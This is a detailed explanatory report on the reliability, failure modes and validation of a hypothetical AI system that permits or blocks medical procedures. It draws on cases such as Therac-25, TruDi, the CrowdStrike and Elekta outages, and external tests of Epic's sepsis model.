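A fault in a controller for one operating room can harm only the patient in that room, but a fault in a system that many patients depend on can stop all their treatments or expose them all to the same danger. No AI system that permits or blocks medical procedures has a record of such failures, but radiotherapy machines, surgical navigation, hospital networks and on-screen alerts do.

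### Losing the second safeguard

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop an unsafe beam. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. In two of the accidents, the operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the machine was still partly set up for the first entry.

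The manufacturer's remedies included a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. Such a circuit works without identifying the software fault, so Leveson and Turner regard it as protection against a wide range of faults. But it has to be separate from the software, and Leveson reports in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

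An independent circuit on a surgical laser could limit the power and firing time whatever the gate's output, but it could not detect that the surgeon was about to destroy a healthy vein. This limitation matters because coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause of accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody planned for. The warfarin block in Philadelphia failed in this way.

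No official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that information about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software is therefore incomplete.

### Wrong guidance during surgery

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, and a navigation system shows them where their instruments are. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

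Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a syndicated Reuters investigation, compares reports from before and after the change. In about the first three years, before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after TruDi allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two of them had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued.

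Reports rose about ninefold, from roughly three a year to 25. Without the number of operations in each period, we can't tell whether TruDi became more dangerous. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the risk in each operation would be the same. The errors may also have nothing to do with AI, because a wrong position on the screen could come either from the instrument tracking that any navigation system needs or from the newer software that labels the anatomy.

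Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The company said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi and the injuries. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them. Both cases were still open in February 2026.

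TruDi is only advisory, so the surgeon could in principle ignore it. But a lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea" he was near the carotid artery. If that is right, he had no independent information to check the screen against. In that situation, a system that is formally advisory can end up determining where an instrument goes.

The FDA's reports are poor evidence of how often AI devices fail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 of them from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither gave any reason to blame the device. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, perhaps because those devices were worse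 or because their manufacturers reported problems more diligently.

Counts can therefore be too high or too low. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and told Reuters that only one was a real miss, though the company has an interest in that conclusion. If nobody connects an injury with the software, no report reaches the FDA and the count is too low.

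### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a fault because the manufacturer or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Recalls include repairs and software fixes as well as removals from the market.

Two studies suggest that manufacturers have recalled about one in 20 AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls of 60 out of 950 devices (6.3%). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 out of 903 (4.8%). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the first study's numbers, although Lee and colleagues took them from the FDA's own recall database.

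The 60 devices in that study had 182 recalls, but one underlying fault could count as several recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

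Ren and colleagues' findings are less conclusive on that point. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, devices with missing study information had a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with a study. But the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high, so there may be no effect.

Their most relevant result for a gate that controls a laser is that manufacturers recalled 29 of the 239 products that combined software with equipment (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Equipment can break, overheat or lose power, so the difference doesn't show that AI is more dangerous when it controls a machine. But a combined product has more ways to fail, and a hospital would lose the laser as well as the software.

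If a hospital had only one system to permit or block treatment, a recall would force it to choose between using a system it knew to be faulty and not treating patients. This could go on for years. Of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Outages

CrowdStrike makes software that protects computers from attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed.

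Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital systems over the internet to detect ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patient care, such as access to health records, scans and fetal monitoring. More than half recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days.

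The scans recorded when a service stopped responding but did not measure harm to patients. Some of the 759 hospitals would probably have had a fault that day without the update, but this accounts for little of the total. One of the two scanning methods found 128 failures on the day of the update, compared with about six on a normal day.

An AI system could assess every patient correctly and still stop working because of a security program on the same computer, such as CrowdStrike's, which has no medical function.

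On 6 April 2021, attackers hit the cloud service of Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy equipment, affecting software that hospitals needed to deliver treatment. Elekta told Becker's Hospital Review that fewer than 50 of the 170 affected customers had trouble treating patients, and that it had restored all its services by 9 April (*Cyberattack on vendor serving cancer centers prompts canceled appointments*). But on 20 April it shut down its older cloud system to contain a security threat, according to a statement in *Yale New Haven Health impacted by data breach at radiation software vendor* (2021). According to SC Magazine's *Elekta sued over ransomware attack*, 40 health systems had disrupted services.

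Pinkham, Sala and colleagues (2021), in *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, describe a radiotherapy department that treated about 260 patients a day across six sites. All six sites stopped treating patients when the department lost the system that checks each treatment against the plan and records the dose, even though the radiation machines still worked.

Two days later, staff began moving some patients to a nearby hospital and loading other patients' plans directly into the machines, using paper charts and checklists in place of the missing system. On the fifth day, Elekta said the repair would take at least another week, so the department built its own server. Some machines were using it by day 13 and the rest by day 20. The last patient treated by the temporary method finished on day 57. Most patients waited at least two days, and some more than two weeks.

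A month after the Elekta attack, another cyberattack stopped radiotherapy in every public department in Ireland (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022, *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*). *Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack* reports that the interruption lasted 12 days and that gaps in treatment can reduce the chance of controlling a tumour.

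If a laser needed authorization from a remote gate, a gate failure would make the laser unusable even though it still worked, as happened with the radiation machines.

### Faults that nobody notices

Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a rule that gives wrong answers can run for months. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reviews about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides, and staff dismissed eight of those eleven about 95% of the time throughout the six months, although regulations required some of these alerts.

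Another of the eleven alerts suddenly became much more frequent in April. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about the same time. The clinic's panel of more than 30 experts on alerts was unfamiliar with this one, so the reviewers had to interview other staff to find out why it existed.

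That alert attracted attention because it fired too often, but an alert that stops firing can go unnoticed because staff have nothing to dismiss or complain about. Suppose a hospital gives isotretinoin a new code in its records, and nobody updates the rule that searches for the old one. The rule would find no patients taking the drug, and staff would see the same screen as on a day when nobody was taking it. Mayo's team looked for alerts whose frequency had doubled or halved, which could reveal such a fault. But they concentrated on the alerts that fired most, so they could easily have missed a rule that had stopped firing.

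A gate that used that rule would permit fully ablative laser treatment for every patient taking isotretinoin. A hospital could catch the fault quickly by submitting a fictitious patient record each morning that the gate should block.

### The same average, a different worst day

In engineering, a common-mode failure is a single fault that disables or causes errors in many sites or safeguards at once. Such faults can be dangerous even when they are no more frequent than local ones.

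Imagine 100 hospitals that each perform 20 laser procedures a day. On any day, each hospital's gate has a 1% chance of failing and wrongly blocking all 20 patients. In one version the hospitals have separate gates that fail independently, and in the other they share one gate with the same 1% chance.

| | 100 separate gates | One shared gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average patients wrongly blocked per day | 20 | 20 |
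| Days a year with any failure | About 231 | About 4 |
| Worst day in a typical year | About 100 patients at 5 hospitals | 2,000 patients at all 100 hospitals |

When hospitals use separate gates, a gate fails somewhere on most days, but other hospitals can usually take the urgent cases. The department that lost Elekta's service could move some of its patients because a nearby hospital was still working. If all the hospitals shared one gate and it failed, there would be nowhere to send those patients.

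Real hospitals are less independent than the ones in the table. The 759 hospitals that Tully and colleagues identified belonged to many health systems, yet one company's update disrupted them on the same day. Separate gates could also fail together if they used the same language model or cloud provider.

Software suppliers often describe reliability as a percentage of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.76 of them. If the laser also depended on the record system, the hospital network and an identity check, each with the same availability, the total downtime would be about 35 hours, assuming the four failed at different times.

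A figure of 99.9% availability doesn't show how the 8.76 hours of downtime it allows each year are distributed. Spread evenly, they come to less than a minute and a half a day, but in one block they could force a hospital to cancel a full day of operations. In the CrowdStrike outage, the median interruption in one of Tully and colleagues' scans was 5.1 hours. A hospital with that interruption and no other could still report 99.9% availability for the year. Disruption from an attack usually lasts much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days, which is as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows in about 66 years.

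### Correcting every hospital at once

Hospitals that share a rule can find its mistakes sooner and need to correct it only once. Suppose a faulty rule harms one patient in 10,000. A hospital that treats 20 patients a day would see a case about every 500 days, while 100 such hospitals together would see one about every five days. If they compared their cases, they might recognise the problem within weeks. If each hospital had its own copy of the rule and learned only from its own patients, the fault would harm 100 patients before every hospital had found it.

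This works only if doctors recognise that the rule caused the harm and report it with enough detail for someone to see the pattern. The missing information that Babic and colleagues found suggests that the FDA's current reports would often be inadequate.

An error can also take longer to fix than to spread. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update over the internet, but someone had to repair each affected computer directly. A central team could replace a bad medical rule in minutes if the gate was still running, but if an update made the lasers' controllers crash, technicians might have to visit every operating room.

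### Comparing the remedies

**Local fallback** protects mainly against outages, since a local copy of a bad rule makes the same mistakes as the original. The timers in Tan and colleagues' laser controller handle messages lost for a few seconds, but a hospital cut off for days would need its own copy of the rules and of the verdicts already issued. Pinkham and colleagues describe a small radiotherapy department that kept its treatment records on a local server and, after a separate attack, restored them within two days from the previous night's backup. It had only about 20 patients a day, so it probably recovered more easily than the six-site department. Attackers can also reach backups, and *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that copies of entire systems may carry the same infection.

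**Staged updates** limit the damage from new faults. If the 100 hospitals in the example tried each update at one site first, an update that blocked everyone would affect 20 patients on the first day instead of 2,000. But the rule that harms one patient in 10,000 would harm about one patient every 500 days at that site, so a week's trial would almost certainly miss it. Staging also delays good updates, so a correction to a rule that is already harming patients may have to go to every hospital with very little testing.

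**Independent interlocks** can act within a fraction of a second, as the Therac-25's shutdown circuit was meant to do. They work only against dangers that a device can measure, and their own failures can stop treatment. An interlock with 99.9% availability would put the laser out of use for up to 8.76 additional hours a year.

**Rehearsed manual operation** covers the widest range of failures, because people can continue without the system when it is down and question it when it seems wrong. But they work more slowly and make mistakes too. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reports that clinicians have had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At a third hospital described by Pinkham and colleagues, an attack in October 2020 disabled the phones, email and appointment records, so staff struggled to work out which patients to contact.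 They treated the most urgent patients within two to four days, while others waited almost two weeks. Because records were missing, three patients received one radiation session too many or too few.

Pinkham and colleagues suggest practising every year for the loss of these systems, and keeping paper records of patients' contact details and the treatments they have had. A laser clinic's drill would also need a form listing the facts that the gate normally checks, and a named person authorised to permit the treatment.

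The less time a hospital's patients can wait, the more of these safeguards it needs. A clinic that treats varicose veins could reasonably rely on staged updates and an independent interlock, and postpone appointments during an outage. A hospital that treats torn retinas would also need a manual procedure that staff could start within minutes, including at night.

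## How could such a system be validated?

A hospital would test a gate in stages, starting with old records, where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and ending by letting it block procedures for real patients. Each stage would leave some questions unanswered.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use and the harm of each error | How sure the gate should be before it blocks | How often it makes errors |
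| Replay past cases | Whether its verdicts fit what happened to earlier patients | How untreated patients would have fared with the procedure |
| Test at outside hospitals | Whether it copes with other patients and other ways of keeping records | Whether it works on live data |
| Run in shadow mode | Its accuracy on current patients | How clinicians react to a block |
| Trial with patients | Whether patients do better with the gate | Very rare harms |
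| Monitor after release | Faults that develop over time | What would have happened without the gate |
| Revalidate after each change | Which verdicts an update alters | Errors that the old and new versions share |

### How sure should the gate be before it blocks?

The intended use has to be specific enough to test. For example, "blocks laser ablation of the great saphenous vein in adults when the vein is healthy" defines which patients to include and what counts as a mistake, while "decides whether laser treatment is appropriate" is too vague.

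The designers then have to compare the harms of the two errors. Call the harm of wrongly withholding a procedure D and the harm of wrongly proceeding P, and let *p* be the probability that the patient is unsuitable. Blocking does harm only if the patient was suitable, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × D. Permitting does harm only if the patient was unsuitable, so its expected harm is *p* × P. Blocking is better when *p* × P is larger than (1 − *p*) × D, which rearranges to:

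*p* > D / (D + P)

If destroying a healthy vein is four times as bad as wrongly delaying a vein treatment, the gate should block when the chance that the treatment is unsuitable exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. For a torn retina, withholding the laser might be 19 times as bad as using it unnecessarily. The threshold would then be 95%, so the gate should almost never block.

The threshold also depends on how easily a clinician can reverse a mistake. If a second surgeon could release a wrongly blocked vein patient within the hour, D might fall to a quarter of its value, and the threshold would drop from 20% to about 6%. A hospital with a fast appeal process can therefore use a more cautious gate.

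The formula requires both harms to be measured on one scale, and no experiment can determine that scale. A patient who dreads surgery and a patient who can't work because of leg pain would weigh the same two errors differently.

### How many of the blocks would be right?

Suppose surgeons plan 10,000 procedures and 2% of the patients, or 200, are unsuitable. The gate has a sensitivity of 90%, so it blocks 180 of the unsuitable patients and permits the other 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly blocks 490 of the 9,800 suitable patients. Only 180 of its 670 blocks, or about 27%, are correct.

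Suitable patients outnumber unsuitable ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false blocks. This surprises many people because both accuracy figures sound high. The table shows results for the same gate with different shares of unsuitable patients.

| Unsuitable patients | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Missed | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 5 | 8% |
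| 2% | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 67% |

A gate that looks useful at a clinic with careless surgeons could therefore do more harm than good at a careful one. In the middle row, the gate does more good than harm only if a wrong procedure is at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal (490 divided by 180). In the top row, a wrong procedure would have to be 11 times as bad.

Catching more unsuitable patients would barely improve the result in the middle row. Even with perfect sensitivity, 29% of the blocks would be correct. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% instead would make 65% of them correct.

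### Past cases and missing outcomes

A team can replay old records quickly and cheaply with every version of the software. But the team has to know the right answer for each patient, and for many patients nobody knows it.

A patient's record cannot show how a procedure would have gone if the patient never had it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces two names for this problem. Machine learning researchers call it "selective labels", because an earlier decision determines which patients have a known outcome. Diagnostic researchers have studied a closely related problem since 1983 as "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. A system that blocks procedures adds to the problem, because each block removes the evidence that could show it was wrong.

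The outcomes needed for validation can be missing for a large share of patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, it could not be determined whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. In many cases doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, and in others the patient had another crisis, such as organ failure.

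Shen and colleagues warn against counting all these patients as people who would not have recovered, because a model trained this way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. Similarly, counting every blocked patient as rightly blocked would give any gate a perfect score on its blocks.

Leaving out patients whose outcomes are unknown is also unsafe. Shen and colleagues compared several models and found that some ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave substantially different predictions for the others. A hospital that tested only on known outcomes could not have distinguished these models, even though it most needs predictions for the patients whose outcomes are in doubt.

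Treated patients pose a milder version of the problem, since a good recovery after vein ablation doesn't prove that the procedure was necessary.

### Why expert agreement is a weak standard

When outcomes are missing, developers often ask specialists what the right decision would have been. Specialists can reliably check whether the software read the record correctly. Any doctor could confirm that a note says "no numbness". But specialists can only predict whether a patient would have benefited from an operation, and several of them can make the same wrong prediction.

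The old rule of waiting six months after isotretinoin before laser treatment shows how a system can agree with experts and still be wrong. In the 1990s, a panel of dermatologists would probably have endorsed the rule. A system that enforced it would have matched the panel almost perfectly, and both would have been wrong about hair removal and fractional lasers.

Experts can also disagree because the answer is uncertain. In the cardiac arrest study, three to five specialists estimated the chance of recovery for each patient whose outcome was unknown. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as outcomes. When they trained their model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known.

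Reviewers who see only the record also miss what it leaves out, such as something the surgeon may have noticed while examining the patient but nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know more than the software does. Without further assumptions, its methods can then only narrow the range in which the software's true performance lies.

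### What happened when outsiders tested the Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of outside testing involves software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model raised alerts but did not block treatment.

Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

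Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from the reference standard. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model may have scored well partly by detecting their suspicions.

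*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals. The lowest is slightly worse than chance, which would give 0.5.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital could tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

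Even the better model produced mostly false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This percentage also depends on how common sepsis is. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.92, yet only 20% of the flagged patients there had sepsis. In Oregon the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because it was more than three times as common there.

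The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Local tuning may explain some of this difference, but as with the British surgical risk models, one cut-off would probably not suit every hospital.

The 2026 study has a weakness that a test of a gate would share. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, but the model's alerts could have prompted those orders, which would make the alerts look more accurate than they were. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital that relied on a gate would have the same problem, so the silent test has to come before the launch.

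### What shadow mode adds

In shadow mode, a system runs on live cases and records its verdicts, but nobody treating the patients sees them. This tests every part of the system, including parts that never fail in the laboratory.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a held-back part of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In shadow mode at a Toronto hospital between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50 and it classed every kidney as needing surgery. A gate that relied on those predictions would have approved every operation.

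The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adjusting for both raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were compressed JPEG files, and many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG brought the AUROC back to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

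A doctor looking at the two kinds of file would probably have seen no difference in the kidney. Replaying old cases could not have exposed the fault either, because they were all in the old format. But the trial could not show whether the infants really needed surgery. It counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated, so if they operated too readily, the model would learn to label too many kidneys as obstructed.

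Other silent tests show much less. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022), Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues ran several AI models during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg. The models analysed a second copy of the video, so a crash could not have disturbed the surgeon. The software ran without a malfunction, but the researchers judged its predictions only by looking at them on the video.

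*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the software's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

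Testing on ordinary patients may not provide enough difficult cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends also testing a system on inputs chosen to be difficult, such as scans distorted by metal implants. For a system that permits or blocks procedures, these could include a patient whose history is split between two files, or a note that lists isotretinoin under a brand name.

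### Finding out about blocked patients

Shadow mode is the simplest remedy for missing outcomes. Patients whom the gate would have blocked still have their procedures, so researchers can see what happens to them. Some outcomes take years to appear, but *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier result that correlates with the outcome of interest. A vein study, for example, could record symptoms after six weeks instead of waiting for leg ulcers.

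Researchers may hold a warning that the surgeon never sees, which raises an ethical problem. Withholding warnings is defensible while nobody knows whether they are accurate, and in the example above nearly three-quarters of them would be false. But someone can check in a minute whether the surgeon has the wrong patient's file or has missed a drug allergy. The study's rules should let an independent monitor report such findings to the surgeon, even though the study then loses those outcomes as evidence. Keeping the gate's verdicts secret becomes harder to justify as evidence of its accuracy grows.

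After the launch, a hospital could use **randomised review**, in which independent clinicians reassess a random sample of blocks and can overturn them. A 10% sample of 670 blocks would contain 67. If reviewers found that 27% of those were right, the true figure for all the blocks could plausibly lie between about 16% and 38%. The main ethical objection is that only the sampled patients get an extra chance of treatment.

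The sample should include permits too, but false permits are much harder to find. The gate in the example permits 9,330 procedures, of which 20 are mistakes. A 10% sample would contain 933 procedures but only about two mistakes.

Reviewers' judgments are still expert opinion. Releasing some blocked patients at random, without a review, would provide stronger evidence, but it would knowingly expose people to procedures that the gate classified as unsuitable for them. That could be acceptable for patients close to the blocking threshold, where the evidence is balanced, if the surgeon still recommends the procedure and the patient agrees to take part. It would be wrong for patients whom the procedure would clearly endanger.

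**Following up overridden blocks** raises the fewest ethical problems, because a clinician has already decided that the patient should be treated. Its results are also the most misleading if taken at face value. Suppose clinicians override 100 of the 670 blocks and 95 of those patients do well. The clinicians presumably chose the patients they were most confident about, so the result is weak evidence about the other 570. Good outcomes after overrides are best treated as a reason to investigate a rule.

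Statisticians have proposed ways to fill in missing outcomes without new patients. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that assume a bad outcome when several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. That assumption would have confirmed the isotretinoin rule, since most doctors refused those patients. The 2023 paper instead uses differences between decision-makers. If a lenient reviewer and a strict one see similar patients, the lenient one's extra approvals show what happens to patients the strict one would refuse. A single system that gave every hospital the same verdict would eliminate this evidence.

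The best combination is probably shadow mode before the launch and randomised review afterwards.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

If a developer tests a gate on *n* cases and finds no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each case has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

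| Claimed error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The approximation fails for very small samples. For the three gallbladder operations, the exact calculation allows a malfunction rate as high as 63%.

A validation set must include enough unsuitable patients. To claim with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than one in 100 of them, a developer must test it on about 300 and find no misses. If 2% of patients are unsuitable, finding 300 takes about 15,000 planned procedures, each with a reliable judgement of whether the patient was suitable. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 470 unsuitable patients.

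The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Results from three hundred patients at one clinic that uses a standard template for its notes would be weak evidence of how the system performs at a clinic where surgeons dictate freely.

### Trials with patients

A gate could be accurate in shadow mode and still do harm in use, because clinicians may forget a patient whose procedure was blocked or change what they write in the record. Only a trial in which the gate blocks procedures can test this. Such a trial also avoids much of the missing-outcome problem. Researchers compare the health of all patients with a planned procedure, with and without the gate, so they don't need to know which individual blocks were right.

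The Philadelphia warfarin trial randomised clinicians, but randomising hospitals (**cluster randomisation**) makes more sense for a gate. Surgeons who share a clinic would soon learn from one another which cases the gate permits, and a laser's gate is hard to switch on and off between patients.

A trial that randomises hospitals needs many of them, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If 1% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between hospitals, a trial of 10,000 patients, with 500 at each of 20 hospitals, would provide about as much information as 1,670 patients with independent outcomes.

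In a **stepped-wedge trial**, every hospital starts without the gate, and groups of hospitals switch it on one after another in random order. This suits a system that needs staff training at each site, and no hospital goes without it permanently. But later patients are more likely to be treated with the gate, so researchers must separate its effect from any general improvement in surgery over the same months. The design also commits every hospital to the gate before anyone knows whether it works. Given what happened in Philadelphia, an ordinary cluster trial with a rule for stopping early seems safer for the first test of a gate that can block treatment.

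The trial may have to be very large. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 patients suffer serious harm within a year, and the gate prevents 18 of those cases, one for every ten unsuitable procedures it blocks. Even if false blocks caused no serious harm, the trial would need roughly 90,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for clustering.

Researchers could reduce this number by running the gate silently at the comparison hospitals and comparing only the patients the active gate blocked with those the silent gate would have blocked. If the remaining harm is spread evenly among all patients, this reduces the requirement to about 10,000 planned procedures in each group. However, surgeons at hospitals with an active gate may write their notes to get procedures approved, and the two sets of flagged patients would then no longer be comparable.

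Most research on AI in surgery has not reached this stage. *Artificial intelligence for surgical services in Australia and New Zealand* (2024) described a shortage of randomised trials and found that most local evidence came from early studies. Washington University's trial of AI advice on blood for surgery is one exception. The British risk models are part of a live preoperative system, but *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* calls for prospective studies of their effect on care.

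Reporting standards make such studies easier to judge. TRIPOD+AI, which the 2026 sepsis study followed, covers studies of prediction models. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations, when staff first use a system with real patients. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report the software version, how the system handled poor or missing data, how people used its output, and what errors it made. For a system that permits or blocks procedures, those details would show whether a "block" was a hard stop and who could override it.

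Following a standard doesn't make a study large or its result reliable. Mascagni and colleagues reported their three operations according to DECIDE-AI.

### Why accuracy can rise while patients suffer

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether its predictions still come true. This can be dangerously misleading for a system that withholds treatment, because withholding treatment can make the predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, and the model predicts shorter survival for those with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

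The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours do | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |

Twenty more patients have died, yet the model looks more accurate because withholding the treatment helped make its prediction true. A gate for planned procedures would have a similar problem, since surgeons would otherwise have treated nearly everyone it assessed. If it blocked patients because they were likely to do badly, it could refuse people who would do even worse without the operation. The probability in the blocking formula therefore has to be the probability that the procedure is wrong for the patient, not the probability of a poor outcome.

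van Amsterdam and colleagues also show the reverse: a policy that helps patients can make a model's predictions look worse. Their proofs assume that everyone or no one received the treatment before, and that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are messier, but simulations with ordinary treatment effects produced the same pattern.

Monitoring should track the health of every patient for whom a surgeon planned a procedure, including those whose procedures the system blocked, and compare it with earlier years or with hospitals that don't use the system. Counts of blocks and overrides can reveal a sudden fault, but they don't measure whether patients are better off.

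Someone also has to act on validation results. *Artificial intelligence for surgical services in Australia and New Zealand* recommends that, before using a surgical AI tool widely, hospitals set up ways to audit, retrain and abandon it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations do any of this.

### Testing each new version

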